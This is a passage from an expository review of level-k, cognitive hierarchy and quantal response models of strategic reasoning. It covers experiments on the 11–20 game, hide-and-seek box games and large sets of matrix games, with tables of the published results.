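In the basic version, 74% of the students asked for 17, 18 or 19, compared with 45% in equilibrium. Afterwards, they unexpectedly had to explain their choice on the back of the form. Almost all of those who chose 17 to 19 described a chain of undercutting, though only 77% of those who chose 17 did. Only one student described 16 as the result of four steps, and nobody explained a lower number that way. People who chose low numbers often said that they had guessed.

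Stopping at three steps, by asking for 17, was a good choice against this group. Given what the others asked for, 17 earned 23 shekels on average, compared with 20.4 for 18 and 20.2 for 19. A fourth step to 16 would have earned 22.4, more than stopping at one or two steps, but only 6% of players took it.

The cognitive hierarchy model with τ at 1.5 predicts choices in this game poorly. It predicts that players at levels 2, 3 and 4 all ask for 18, because they expect so many opponents to ask for 19, and that only 4% of the population asks for 17. The best-fitting τ was 2.36. Arad and Rubinstein found no sign of cognitive hierarchy reasoning in the students' explanations, although they accept that a student who wrote "most people will choose 19" might also have expected a few people to choose 20 without mentioning them.

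The results from the variants are hard to reconcile with any fixed distribution of levels. The cycle rule changes neither the equilibrium nor any step in the chain of best responses, and Arad and Rubinstein assigned it to students at random. Yet level 1 rose from 12% to 47% of choices, and level 3 fell from 32% to 10%. Arad and Rubinstein suggest that the extra rule made 20 more prominent, so more students expected others to choose it. The costless version had much the same effect, probably because its instructions also single out 20. That version was meant to test whether people stop at 17 because they don't want to give up more sure money, but they didn't go further even when a further step was free.

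With only 15 seconds to decide, people asked for lower numbers. If a lower number always meant more steps of reasoning, time pressure would have made people reason more, which is implausible. The share choosing 17, 18 or 19 fell from 68% to 46%, and 15, in the middle of the range, became the most common choice. The choices no longer differed significantly from equilibrium, but Lindner and Sutter say the match may be a coincidence. Their data are also compatible with half the players following the equilibrium and half choosing at random. Fifteen of the 80 people missed the deadline, so the table leaves out the slowest. All the players then repeated the game five times with a fixed partner, without time pressure and with feedback after each round, and still didn't approach equilibrium.

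### Expecting other people to be erratic

People may ask for 17, 18 or 19 for reasons other than undercutting. All three were worth more than 20 against the actual choices, so a theory of noisy best response also predicts that people will often choose them. Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2016), in *Noisy Introspection in the “11–20” Game*, separated the two explanations by putting the ten amounts in a row of boxes. A player receives the amount in the chosen box, plus 20 points if that box is immediately to the left of the other player's.

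When the boxes hold the amounts in increasing order, the game is the same as the original. In the "extreme" order, the boxes run from 19 down to 11, with 20 still at the right-hand end. If level 0 takes the 20, levels 1, 2 and 3 should choose the same boxes as in the original game, which now contain 11, 12 and 13. Many people instead chose the 19 at the far left, nine steps from the 20.

Choosing 11 gives up 9 points, so it is worthwhile only if the probability that the other player takes the 20 is above 45%. Choosing 19 gives up only one point, so a 5% chance that the other player takes 18 is enough to justify it. Someone who expects some erratic play will therefore find 19 attractive.

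Goeree and colleagues built this into a model called noisy introspection. Level 0 chooses at random, and each higher level makes a quantal response to the noisy choices of the level below. They estimated the parameters of several models from the original game and used those estimates to predict choices in five other games. Two of these had rearranged boxes, and three had amounts from 1 to 10 and a bonus of 8. The scores measure completeness, the share of the achievable improvement over random guessing that a model's predictions capture.

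| Model | Choices in the five other games | Stated beliefs in all six games |
|---|---|---|
| Level-k, four versions | 17% to 60% | −6% to −1% |
| Nash equilibrium with logit errors | 63% | 44% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 79% | 66% |
| Noisy introspection | 81% | 64% |

The belief scores come from asking each player how many of the 23 others in the session would choose each box. Most players spread their answers over three to seven boxes, whereas strategic players in the level-k model expect one particular choice. (Goeree and colleagues left out the cognitive hierarchy model, which they say performs much like some of the level-k and Nash versions.)

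These results are stronger evidence against the assumption that players are certain about the other player than against levels of reasoning. Noisy introspection also has levels, with an estimated τ of 1.39. Quantal response equilibrium has no levels and predicts the group's choices about as well, but it predicts individuals' choices less well. In three plays of the same game, 27% of players made the same choice every time, while noisy introspection predicts 17% and quantal response equilibrium predicts 6%.

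### When another step is worth the effort

People stop after two or three undercuts even though the next one is easy. Arad and Rubinstein infer that these players don't expect others to take more than two steps. They suggest that this expectation may itself come from a mental limit, since most people lose track of a sentence with four nested thoughts ("A thinks that B thinks that..."). But they also point out that a player can work down from 20 by remembering only the last number, without holding such a thought.

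Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, propose a model that keeps ability and belief apart. Each further step of reasoning has a cost c(k), which depends on the person and the kind of game, and a value v(k), which depends on the payoffs. The person goes on as long as the next step is worth its cost, and stops at the first k for which

c(k) ≤ v(k) and c(k+1) > v(k+1).

This k is the person's cognitive bound. People compare costs and values only one step ahead, since they can't weigh insights they haven't had yet. The claim is that people behave as if they calculated these costs and values, though they don't have to do so consciously.

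The bound limits a player's request but doesn't fully determine it. Suppose Ann's bound is 4 and she thinks Bob will stop after one step. She asks for 18, as a level-2 player would, though she understands the case for 17 and 16. If she comes to think that Bob reasons further, she will ask for less, but never below 16. If her bound were 2, she would ask for 18 whichever belief she held about Bob. A single request of 18 therefore doesn't show whether her bound is 2 or 4, but changing her opponent can reveal the difference. A larger bonus makes each step more valuable and can raise the bound itself.

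Alaoui and Penta tested this on 120 students at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. They changed the game to give both players 10 extra tokens for a tie. This makes the best response to 11 another 11 instead of 20, so further steps of reasoning never lead back to a high number.

To vary beliefs about opponents, Alaoui and Penta sorted the students into two groups. Some sessions separated mathematics and science students from humanities students. The other sessions grouped students by their score on a test of logic puzzles and told them whether it was high or low. The higher group below combines the science students and the high scorers, whom Alaoui and Penta expected others to regard as better at such games. Everyone played against their own group and against the other group. They also played against a number that someone in the other group had chosen when facing a member of their own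 group. This last condition tests what students believe about their opponents' beliefs. A science student who thinks that humanities students ask for less when they face science students should ask for more here than when playing a humanities student directly.

The table gives the average request for bonuses of 20 and 80 tokens.

| Opponent | Higher group, bonus 20 | Higher group, bonus 80 | Lower group, bonus 20 | Lower group, bonus 80 |
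|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own group | 17.3 | 16.8 | 16.9 | 16.2 |
| Other group | 17.7 | 17.1 | 16.8 | 16.0 |
| Other group, playing among themselves | 17.9 | 16.8 | 16.9 | 16.0 |

(For the lower group with a bonus of 80, the paper's text gives averages of about 15.6, but its regressions agree with the figures here.)

The larger bonus lowered requests in all six comparisons, each statistically significant. Alaoui and Penta conclude that people think further when more is at stake. But requests could fall for a simpler reason, without anybody thinking harder. A player who is unsure what the opponent will do has to weigh each token given up against the chance of winning the bonus. With a bonus of 20, giving up one more token is worthwhile if it raises that chance by 5 percentage points, while with a bonus of 80, 1.25 points are enough.

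An additional treatment tested whether the larger bonus mattered only through a player's own payoffs. Forty students played for a bonus of 80 against numbers that others had chosen when playing for 20. If only their own payoffs mattered, their requests should have fallen about as far as when both sides had the larger bonus. In the higher group, when the opponents' numbers came from the lower group playing among themselves, most of the fall appeared only once the opponents had the larger bonus too. Players therefore seem to have considered how the larger bonus would affect their opponents' reasoning. The group was small, though, and Alaoui and Penta urge caution because the instructions were so complicated.

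The evidence on opponents is mixed. With a bonus of 20, the higher group asked for more when facing the lower group, as the model predicts for people who reason less deeply than they could against weaker opponents. The difference was only marginally significant when they simply faced the lower group, but clearly significant when the lower group had played among themselves. The lower group didn't adjust at all, which is compatible with the model if its members were already reasoning as deeply as they could. But the step from the second row to the third, which isolates beliefs about beliefs, made no significant difference for either group with a bonus of 20. With a bonus of 80, it made a significant difference for the higher group, but in the direction opposite to the model's prediction. Inferring levels directly from the numbers would also imply that the lower group reasoned further, since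 its average was lower in every condition.

Alaoui and Penta also tried removing the limit. They explained to 80 of the students how the reasoning leads to 11, then had them play against people who hadn't heard the explanation. If the students had previously stopped only because of their beliefs about such opponents, their requests shouldn't have changed. The requests fell, so some students had apparently reached their own limit before. Alaoui and Penta acknowledge that the explanation may also have changed what the students believed about others. They later developed this approach in *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning* (2017) and concluded that neither ability nor belief alone explains how far people reason.

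### Carrying the cost–benefit model to other games

The 2014 paper also applies the model to experiments by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt. In one version of matching pennies, one player's payoff for a particular outcome was raised from 80 to 320. In equilibrium, that player should still choose each action half the time, but 96% chose the action with the raised payoff, and 84% of their opponents chose the best response to it. Alaoui and Penta assumed that there are two types of player, one with higher reasoning costs, and set the share of the high-cost type at 32% to match the opponents' 84%. With the same share and a payoff of 44 instead of 320, the model predicts that 100% of players on one side and 84% on the other will choose the most common action, and the actual figures were 98% and 80%. In a coordination game with a tempting distraction, the model predicts that 34% of pairs will reach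 the better equilibrium, and 32% did.

These are close matches for such different games. But Alaoui and Penta fitted more than the share of high-cost players, which they describe as the only free parameter. They also used the first game to choose how many steps apart the two types were, from several cases that give different predictions. In the coordination game, they assumed that payoff differences were large enough to make the high-cost players stop at the point that fit the data. The model is a promising attempt to explain why levels vary between games, but this exercise doesn't yet show that it can predict them in advance.

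### Telling players whom they face

Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012) tested beliefs more directly in *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, using the original guessing game with a multiplier of two-thirds. They told undergraduates that their opponents were fellow undergraduates, graduate students trained in game theory, or computers choosing at random. The undergraduates guessed lower numbers against the graduate students than against each other. Agranov and colleagues conclude that a person's guess depends so much on what they expect of the others that it may not show their true level.

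This shows that many people can adjust their level, but not how far they could go. A player who drops from 33 to 22 when facing graduate students might have reached their limit or might think graduate students stop at 33.

### Ring games

Terri Kneeland's *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality* (2015) measures beliefs about rationality without assuming anything about level 0. It uses four-player ring games like those of Chen and colleagues, where the chain of reasoning starts from the fourth player's dominant action. Subjects played all four positions in two such games, which differed only in the fourth player's payoffs, so that player had a different dominant action in each.

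A rational person in the fourth position switches to the new dominant action. In the third position, their own payoffs are the same in both games, so they have a reason to switch only if they believe the fourth player is rational. In the second position, they must also believe the third player holds this belief, and the first position requires one more layer of belief. The position at which someone stops responding to the change therefore shows the highest order of rationality their choices support.

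| Order | What the person's choices reflect | Share reaching at least this order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Being rational | 93% |
| 2 | Also believing that others are rational | 71% |
| 3 | Also believing that others believe this | 44% |
| 4 | One further layer of belief | 22% |

More than a fifth of the subjects reached the highest level of reasoning the design could measure, but in the 11–20 game almost nobody explained a choice with four steps of reasoning. The dominant action may help, because it gives the reasoning a starting point that doesn't depend on a guess about how unsophisticated people behave. If so, the 11–20 results understate how many steps people can reason through.

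Kneeland's method assumes that people at a given order ignore payoffs further along the ring. But someone may think carefully about the fourth player's payoffs while doubting that the fourth player is rational. Such a person might, for example, expect the fourth player to go for the largest possible prize, and choose accordingly. Their choices would put them at a low order, even though they had reasoned about another person's thinking.

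*Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?* examines how common such cases are. The experiment uses choices in games to detect reasoning about others, without separately testing intelligence or sophistication. For at least 60% of subjects, limited ability can't explain their departure from the standard assumption that everyone is rational, believes the others are rational, and so on without end. These subjects could reason about other people's reasoning, but seem to have relied on simple rules of thumb. This is consistent with Alaoui and Penta's evidence that some students had reached their limit, since up to 40% of subjects here may have done so too. The result also means that a low level is a poor measure of ability for most people, whose choices may change as soon as they learn something new about their opponent.

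## Hide-and-seek and the behaviour of level 0

In hide-and-seek, a level-k model's predictions depend almost entirely on its assumption about level 0, unlike in ring games or the 11–20 game. If level 0 picks a box uniformly at random, every box is an equally good response, so the model predicts nothing unless level 0 reacts to the labels on the boxes.

### A prize in one of four boxes

In the 1990s, Ariel Rubinstein and Amos Tversky, later joined by Dana Heller, ran the best-known hide-and-seek experiments. One player hides a prize in one of four boxes in a row, labelled A, B, A and A. The other player opens one box and wins if the prize is inside. Otherwise the hider wins. Both players know the labels and their order.

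If the hider used one box more than a quarter of the time, a seeker who knew this would always open the box the hider used most, and the hider would then do better to switch to another. If the seeker opened some box less than a quarter of the time, the hider would put the prize there. In equilibrium, both players therefore choose each box a quarter of the time, regardless of its label, and the seeker finds the prize 25% of the time.

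Actual players favoured the third box, which researchers call "central A".

| | First A | B | Central A | Last A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 53 hiders | 9% | 36% | 40% | 15% |
| 62 seekers | 13% | 31% | 45% | 11% |

With these choices, seekers would find the prize 32% of the time. Hiders could have done much better by choosing the last box, where seekers would find the prize only 11% of the time, compared with 45% in central A.

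The pattern held in five similar versions of the game. Some put the B in third place or used the numbers 1 to 4 instead of letters. In others, the hider concealed a mine and wanted the seeker to find it, which swaps the two roles. *Fatal Attraction* (Crawford and Iriberri, 2007) combined all six versions, counting the number 3 as the central A and 2 as the B. Central A was chosen by 37% of the 624 hiders and 46% of the 560 seekers.

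Rubinstein and Tversky thought the results showed "little or no strategic thinking" and that players simply avoided the ends of the row. Crawford and Iriberri doubted that people would fail to think strategically in such a simple game. Avoiding the ends also doesn't explain why seekers favoured central A more than hiders did. Quantal response equilibrium doesn't explain this difference either, because it makes the same prediction as Nash equilibrium here.

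### Crawford and Iriberri's explanation

In Crawford and Iriberri's model, level 0 favours "salient" boxes, meaning those that stand out. B stands out because of its label, and the two end boxes because of their position, which leaves central A as the least salient. Level 0 has the same tendencies whether hiding or seeking, and exists only in the minds of the other players. In the version that fits best, it chooses each end box more often than B, and B more often than central A.

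A level-1 hider picks central A, where a level-0 seeker is least likely to look. A level-1 seeker opens one of the ends, where a level-0 hider is most likely to put the prize. The higher levels follow from these two choices, and players choose at random between equally good boxes.

| Level | Estimated share | Hider's choice | Seeker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | Central A | Either end |
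| 2 | 32% | B or central A | Central A |
| 3 | 24% | Any box except central A | B or central A |
| 4 | 25% | Either end | Any box except central A |

Level 5 would choose like level 1, and the cycle would repeat. The hiders who choose central A are all of level 1 and half of level 2, or 35% of hiders. The seekers who choose it are all of level 2 and half of level 3, or 44% of seekers. Seekers choose central A more often than hiders as long as levels 2 and 3 together are more than twice as common as level 1. The model therefore explains the difference between the roles without assuming that hiders and seekers think differently.

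Three rival models fit the data slightly better than Crawford and Iriberri's. One had a level 0 that avoids salient boxes, and another had a level 0 that favours them as a seeker but avoids them as a hider. The third was an equilibrium model in which seekers enjoy choosing salient boxes and hiders dislike it, but the effect had to be almost twice as strong for hiders, for no obvious reason. Crawford and Iriberri then estimated each model on one version of the game and used it to predict play in the other five. Their model predicted better than two of the rivals, but the one with a different level 0 for each role had a 10% smaller error than theirs.

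Crawford and Iriberri also applied their estimated shares of players at each level to a card game by Barry O'Neill, in which players choose an ace, a 2, a 3 or a joker. In equilibrium, both players choose the joker 40% of the time. In the first round, 56% of players in one role and 64% in the other chose it, and the model predicted 56% and 51%. These predictions are closer than those of equilibrium, but Crawford and Iriberri had again chosen the variant of level 0 that fitted best. In another similar game, no model predicted well.

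### Measuring what stands out

Crawford and Iriberri inferred what level 0 finds salient from the same choices they wanted to explain. Wolff's *On the Salience-Based Level-k Model* measured salience separately. The first version, from 2014, reports four experiments. In one, people clicked on any box they liked, with no game to play. In another, people estimated how often others had clicked on each box, and in a third, people who had just played hide-and-seek made the same estimates. In a fourth, a class ranked the boxes by salience, with a prize for matching the most common ranking. A revised version added two experiments in which people rated how conspicuous each box was, with or without a description of the game.

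| Measure | People | First A | B | Central A | Last A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks on any box | 405 | 21% | 38% | 35% | 6% |
| Estimated clicks | 72 | 21% | 41% | 22% | 15% |
| Average rank (1 = most salient) | 30 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Estimated clicks, after playing | 156 | 19% | 39% | 24% | 18% |
| Rating out of 10 | 90 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Rating out of 10, game described | 90 | 3.8 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 4.0 |

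B ranked first on every measure, and central A never ranked last. This contradicts Crawford and Iriberri's model, in which level 0 players prefer the ends to B and like central A least.

The model fits much worse with measured salience. The log likelihood of the original hide-and-seek data is −1,641 under equilibrium and −1,564 under Crawford and Iriberri's model (closer to zero is better). Wolff's best fit with measured salience was −1,616, and it required an odd population, with 38% at level 0, 14% at level 1, nobody at level 2 and 48% at level 3. In this version, no level of seeker chooses central A more than about a third of the time, so no mixture of levels can reach the observed 46%.

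Wolff then changed the model so that players facing several equally good boxes favour the more salient ones instead of choosing at random, and the next level up knows this. Under the estimates from people who had just played, a level-1 seeker opens B, so a level-2 hider is equally safe in the other three boxes. Salience makes this hider choose central A 39% of the time, compared with about 30% for each end. A level-3 seeker therefore always opens central A. With 44% of players at level 3, the model comes close to the share of seekers who chose central A, and the log likelihood improves to −1,570.

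People with no reason to prefer one box plausibly choose the one that catches their eye. But the improvement depends on a small difference in salience. If the ends stood out slightly more than central A, level-3 seekers would all open an end box instead. The modified model's log likelihood is only −1,621 when the conspicuousness ratings replace the estimated clicks.

### One level 0 for several games

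If level-0 players don't think strategically, they should react to the same labels in the same way whatever the game. In *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?*, Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014) tested this without assuming anything about which labels are salient. They used sets of four or eight labelled boxes in which one label was the odd one out, such as "love" among "hate", "detest" and "dislike". Two hundred people played hide-and-seek. Another 80 played a coordination game, in which both players win if they choose the same box, and a mismatching game, in which both win if they choose different ones.

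Choices in the coordination game show what level 0 prefers. Level 1 picks level 0's most common choice, level 2 picks the same item to match level 1, and higher levels do the same. If most people choose the odd item in this game, it must be level 0's favourite. The choices in the other games follow from that preference.

| Role | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Odd item | Odd item | Odd item | Odd item |
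| Mismatching | Another box | Odd item | Another box | Odd item |
| Hider | Another box | Another box | Odd item | Odd item |
| Seeker | Odd item | Another box | Another box | Odd item |

At each of levels 1, 2 and 3, players in exactly one of the three roles other than coordination choose the odd item, and at level 4 players in all three do. Averaged over these roles, people should therefore choose it at least a third of the time, whatever the share of players at each level. This prediction assumes that the level shares are the same in every role, but Hargreaves Heap and colleagues argue that moderate differences would have little effect on it.

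| Share choosing the odd item | Four boxes | Eight boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 79% | 76% |
| Mismatching | 23% | 15% |
| Hiders | 15% | 9% |
| Seekers | 28% | 25% |
| Average without coordination | 22% | 16% |
| Lowest average the model allows, with errors | 31% | 28% |

The averages are well below the model's minimum, even after allowing for errors based on the coordination game. Hiders and players in the mismatching game also chose the odd item less often when there were eight boxes, although the model implies that the number of boxes shouldn't matter. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues conclude that level 0 would have to change with the player's role. Such a level 0 would already include the strategic thinking that the model is supposed to explain.

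In *“Fatal Attraction” and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames*, Crawford (2018) replied that the test was unfair because even a naive person can tell a coordination game from hide-and-seek. In coordination games, people often use "team reasoning", choosing the rule that would work best if everyone followed it. Crawford therefore did not expect a level-k model to describe those games, and proposed a hybrid theory that assigns different kinds of reasoning to different games. He also criticised the use of emotionally loaded labels such as "Hitler". However, Hargreaves Heap and colleagues found that the average was still too low when they looked only at neutral labels.

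The point about team reasoning is serious because, without the coordination games, nothing in the experiment shows what level 0 prefers. But Wolff's measurements can provide that evidence. Seventy-two people played the mismatching game with the original A, B, A, A boxes, and Wolff predicted their choices using level shares estimated from hide-and-seek.

| | First A | B | Central A | Last A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
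| Actual choices | 15% | 26% | 40% | 18% |
| Crawford and Iriberri's model | 28% | 22% | 22% | 28% |
| Wolff's modified model | 14% | 44% | 28% | 14% |

Neither model predicts that central A will be the favourite. Wolff had measured salience again for the modified model, among people who had just played the mismatching game, so a change in what stands out can't explain that model's failure. Giving each person a level 0 based on their own estimates didn't help much. The best fit then put 91% of people at level 0, and B was still the predicted favourite. Predicting 25% for every box, as in the symmetric equilibrium, gives a smaller mean squared error than any of these models.

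Crawford's hybrid theory would therefore need both an exception for coordination games and a way to predict which kind of reasoning a game will trigger. Crawford acknowledges that nobody has yet defined team reasoning for games other than pure coordination games.

### What a free level 0 can fit

Hargreaves Heap and colleagues also asked how impressive it is that a level-k model fits the hide-and-seek data. They described each possible result by the hiders' favourite choice, the seekers' favourite choice and which group favoured its choice more strongly. If the two ends are treated as one option, there are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible patterns. A level-k model can produce seven of them with plausible level shares and either of the two versions of level 0 that Crawford and Iriberri considered.

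Crawford objects that this count treats all 18 patterns as equally likely. He thinks the observed pattern is informative because theories based on equilibrium can't explain the difference between hiders and seekers without assuming it. This is a fair defence of iterated best responses as an idea, but it depends on how reliable the pattern is. Seekers favour central A in most of the data, but hiders do so less consistently. In the games of Hargreaves Heap and colleagues that most resemble the original, hiders chose each end slightly more often than the central box. Among 208 hiders in a German experiment that Wolff reanalysed, 30% chose central A and 29% chose B.

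With fewer restrictions, a level-k model can fit almost any data. Crawford and Iriberri point out that if level 0 can differ between roles and some real players can be at level 0, researchers can make the model fit almost perfectly by setting level 0 to match the observed choices. They ruled this out by assuming that no real players are at level 0. Even so, the model makes a real prediction only if researchers fix level 0 before they see the choices, either by measuring it separately or by using a rule they have already tested in other games.

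People may also reason less about their opponents in these games than a good fit suggests. Wolff (2021) found that people's choices cluster on certain boxes in much the same way when they bet in individual lotteries, and that this pattern is common even among hiders, who lose by choosing a popular box.

### Starting points in players' own words

Researchers can also find out where people's reasoning starts by having them explain it to someone. In *Out of your mind*, Burchardi and Penczynski (2014) did this with a guessing game played in teams of two. Each player sent their teammate a suggested choice and one message justifying it, before seeing the teammate's message. Both then made a final choice, and the computer picked one of the two for the team. This gave players a reason to explain their reasoning clearly.

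The average starting point in the messages didn't differ significantly from 50, and almost 60% of the players at level 1 or above started from exactly 50. This supports the usual assumption for that game. Burchardi and Penczynski also estimate that about a third of players didn't reason strategically.

Penczynski (2016), in *Strategic Thinking: The Influence of the Game*, used the same method for hide-and-seek with the A, B, A, A boxes. One hider wrote that hiding the prize behind the B "is dangerous" because seekers would be drawn to it, and suggested the last A. Two research assistants classified this as level 1, with a level-0 seeker who favours B. Across three versions of the game, 130 of the 180 players whose starting point was clear started from the contrast between the B and the As. The other 50 distinguished the ends from the middle, and most of them expected level 0 to prefer the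 middle. Very few players, then, started from the level 0 in Crawford and Iriberri's best-fitting model, which mainly chooses the ends.

In the version with a prize, players also expected naive hiders and seekers to behave differently. The estimated probability that they expected a naive seeker to favour B was 72%, compared with 30% for a naive hider. The people whom the assistants placed at level 0 behaved similarly. Of the 28 who needed to match the other player, 10 chose B, but only 1 of the 25 who needed to avoid a match did. In the version with a mine, however, players expected both naive hiders and naive seekers to avoid B.

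These findings support what Hargreaves Heap and colleagues suspected, that level 0 depends on the role. They also make the levels harder to define. A hider who avoids B because it seems too obvious could be at level 0, with an instinct that suits the role, or at level 1, responding to a seeker who is drawn to B. Penczynski often counts such instincts as part of level 0, which helps explain why his average level for the prize version is 1.24, compared with 2.55 in Crawford and Iriberri's estimates. He notes that assuming the same level 0 for both roles would raise his figure, but not enough to close the gap.

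## Comparing the models on large sets of matrix games

A researcher who adjusts level 0 after seeing the choices can make a level-k model fit almost any hide-and-seek data. One safeguard is to estimate a model on some games and test it on others. Matrix games, which set out every payoff in a table, suit this purpose because experimenters have collected choices in hundreds of them. Most experimenters also avoided labels or stories that might make one action stand out.

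### Stahl and Wilson's types

Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson built the first such collections, with 400 choices in ten games in 1994 and 576 choices in twelve games in 1995. Their games had two players with three actions each. Players earned points, and each point gave a 1% chance of winning a small cash prize.

Stahl and Wilson's model, now known as quantal level-k, has levels 0, 1 and 2, with quantal responses instead of exact best responses. Level-2 players can also misjudge level 1's precision. If they underestimate it, they expect level 1's choices to be closer to random, which has much the same effect as expecting to meet some level-0 players as well. Stahl and Wilson preferred this second interpretation. In 1994 they estimated that nobody was at level 0, and in 1995 they estimated that 17% were, with an interval from 6% to 30%.

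They also allowed for people who play the equilibrium, and in 1995 for "worldly" players, who respond to a mixture of low-level and equilibrium players. An equilibrium type doesn't fit in a hierarchy that starts from random play, but some of the choices are hard to explain without one. The main examples are in the three 1995 games that Camerer and colleagues left out of their estimate, where many people chose an equilibrium action that no level of reasoning leads to. Adding an equilibrium type improves the fit in such games, but it doesn't explain why the same students would find the equilibrium in those games and not in others.

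### Predicting games the model hasn't seen

Wright and Leyton-Brown (2017), in *Predicting human behavior in unrepeated, simultaneous-move games*, pooled these two collections with eight others, which gave them 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games, 108 of which had three actions per player. They divided the games into ten parts, estimated each model on nine of them and used it to predict choices in the tenth. Each part served once as the test, and they repeated the procedure with ten different divisions. They kept all the choices from a game in the same part, so no model was estimated on data from the games it had to predict. They scored each model by its likelihood, the probability it gave to the choices people made.

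This test is stricter than the usual one, which measures how well a model fits the data used to estimate it. Within a data set, a model had the same rank on both tests only 45% of the time. One variant ranked fifth in fit but fourteenth in prediction.

They compared five models:

| Model | What players believe about the others | Errors in players' own choices | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal response equilibrium | The truth | Quantal response | 1 |
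| Level-k | Everyone is one level lower | A fixed chance of a random mistake | 4 |
| Poisson cognitive hierarchy | A mixture of all lower levels | None above level 0 | 1 |
| Quantal level-k | Everyone is one level lower, with a precision that players may misjudge | Quantal response | 5 |
| Noisy introspection | The result of unlimited reasoning in which each further step is noisier | Quantal response | 2 |

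(The version of noisy introspection that Goeree and colleagues used for the 11–20 game has separate levels, but this one doesn't.)

The comparison could include Nash equilibrium only with an added chance of random choice, because in 82% of the games at least one player chose an action that every equilibrium gives a probability of zero. In the best-fitting version, random choice made up well over half of the prediction.

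Quantal level-k, which combines steps of reasoning with noisy responses, predicted the pooled data best, and in most of the individual studies no other model did significantly better. Neither steps of reasoning nor noisy responses alone predicted as well. Level-k and the Poisson cognitive hierarchy beat quantal response equilibrium and noisy introspection on the pooled data, but did worse than them in five of the ten studies. Level-k and the Poisson hierarchy usually performed about equally well.

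Equilibrium with errors did worse than all five models in every study but two. One exception was Stahl and Wilson's 1995 experiment. Wright and Leyton-Brown suggest that its participants, advanced finance and accounting students, may have been unusual. The three games with popular equilibrium actions are probably part of the reason too.

Small differences in how well models predict each choice become very large differences in likelihood over a large dataset. The Poisson cognitive hierarchy made the pooled test choices about 10⁹⁰ times as probable as random guessing did. Each test part contains nearly 1,400 choices, so the model made a typical choice only about 1.16 times as probable. In a game with three actions, that is 39% instead of 33%. These models predict much better than chance, but they are still little help in predicting what any one person will do.

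### Joining the hierarchy to quantal response

The best parameters for quantal level-k were odd. Level-1 players had a precision of 0.16, but level-2 players acted as if level-1 players' precision were only 0.05. In line with Stahl and Wilson's interpretation, Wright and Leyton-Brown suspected that this was an indirect way of giving level-2 players cognitive hierarchy beliefs. They therefore tested 29 variants that differed in the number of levels, in what players believed about the mix of levels, and in whether they judged each other's precision correctly.

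The last column below gives the power of ten by which a model beat random guessing, so 110.5 means 10¹¹⁰·⁵.

| Variant, all with quantal response | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 0 and 1 only | 2 | 87.4 |
| Poisson levels, level-k beliefs | 2 | 106.9 |
| Poisson levels, cognitive hierarchy beliefs | 2 | 110.5 |
| Original quantal level-k | 5 | 108.7 |
| Levels 0 to 3, level-k beliefs, precision possibly misjudged | 7 | 113.5 |
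| Levels 0 to 3, cognitive hierarchy beliefs, precision possibly misjudged | 8 | 113.1 |

The two Poisson models differ only in what players believe about others' levels, and the one with cognitive hierarchy beliefs clearly predicts better. This advantage disappears when the models allow players to misjudge each other's precision. People seem to expect a good deal of erratic play from others, but these data can't show whether they expect it from level-0 players or from careless players at higher levels.

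Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend the Poisson model with cognitive hierarchy beliefs, because it has only two parameters and predicts almost as well as the most flexible variants. The best values were τ = 1.12 and a precision of 0.20, with payoffs measured in cents.

Rogers and colleagues had already combined the two ideas in their family of models. In their own experiment, with 17 games, they found clear evidence of noisy choice, but only some games gave evidence that people underestimate others' precision. They compared how well the models fit the data but did not test them on new games. They also required higher levels to be more precise, while Wright and Leyton-Brown's simpler model gives every level above 0 the same precision.

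### Is τ really 1.5?

Camerer and colleagues offered τ = 1.5 as a reasonable guess for new games, but other researchers often cite it as an established finding. Wright and Leyton-Brown checked it with a Bayesian analysis of the Poisson cognitive hierarchy without quantal response. They treated all values of τ from 0 to 10 as equally likely in advance, calculated how probable each value made the observed choices, and converted the results into a probability for each value. For the pooled data, τ lies between 0.70 and 0.76 with a probability of more than 99%. (The paper's introduction also gives a range of 0.51 to 0.59. This comes from an earlier version, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2012), in *Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Behavioral Game Theory Models For Predicting Human Behavior*, which used 3,600 choices from nine of the studies.)

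The median estimate was below 1 in eight of the ten studies. Only Stahl and Wilson's 1994 data supported the recommended value, with a median of 1.43. In the four games with more than five actions, the median was only 0.22. This suggests that the estimates are not low just because higher levels are hard to detect in games with three actions, where several levels have to share an action.

This is good evidence against using 1.5 as a default, but 0.73 isn't a reliable replacement. The 2012 and 2017 ranges don't overlap even though both come from largely the same experiments, so the estimate depends on how much weight each study gets. The narrow range for the pooled data measures uncertainty about the best single value for that pool, not how well that value would suit another set of games.

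A low τ can reflect mistakes as well as shallow reasoning. The Poisson cognitive hierarchy model allows for errors only at level 0, so mistakes by players at any level lower the estimated τ. At τ = 0.73, the model puts 48% of people at level 0. If higher-level players can also make mistakes, the best-fitting τ rises to 1.12 and the share at level 0 falls to 33%.

Even 33% is far more level-0 players than most level-k researchers assume, though it is close to the share of non-strategic players that Burchardi and Penczynski found in people's messages to their teammates. The estimate may be higher than researchers assume partly because of the estimation method. Wright and Leyton-Brown point out in the 2012 version that they treated every choice as separate, while earlier studies looked for the type that best explained all of one person's choices. They accept that a large share of level-0 players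 could also mean that the model is wrong in some other way.

### A level 0 that looks at payoffs

If a third of people are at level 0, how level 0 plays matters a great deal. Few people would choose at random if one action had a low payoff whatever the other players did. *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) tests six simple rules on the same ten studies. Someone could apply these rules to any payoff table without predicting how others will pursue their own interests. A combination of four of the rules predicted best.

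The last column shows these rules applied to the game with actions X, Y and Z. In that game, 63% of the students studied by Rogers and colleagues chose Z, although no level predicts that choice.

| Rule | Action it recommends | In the game with X, Y and Z |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmax | The one with the highest best-case payoff | Y (91) |
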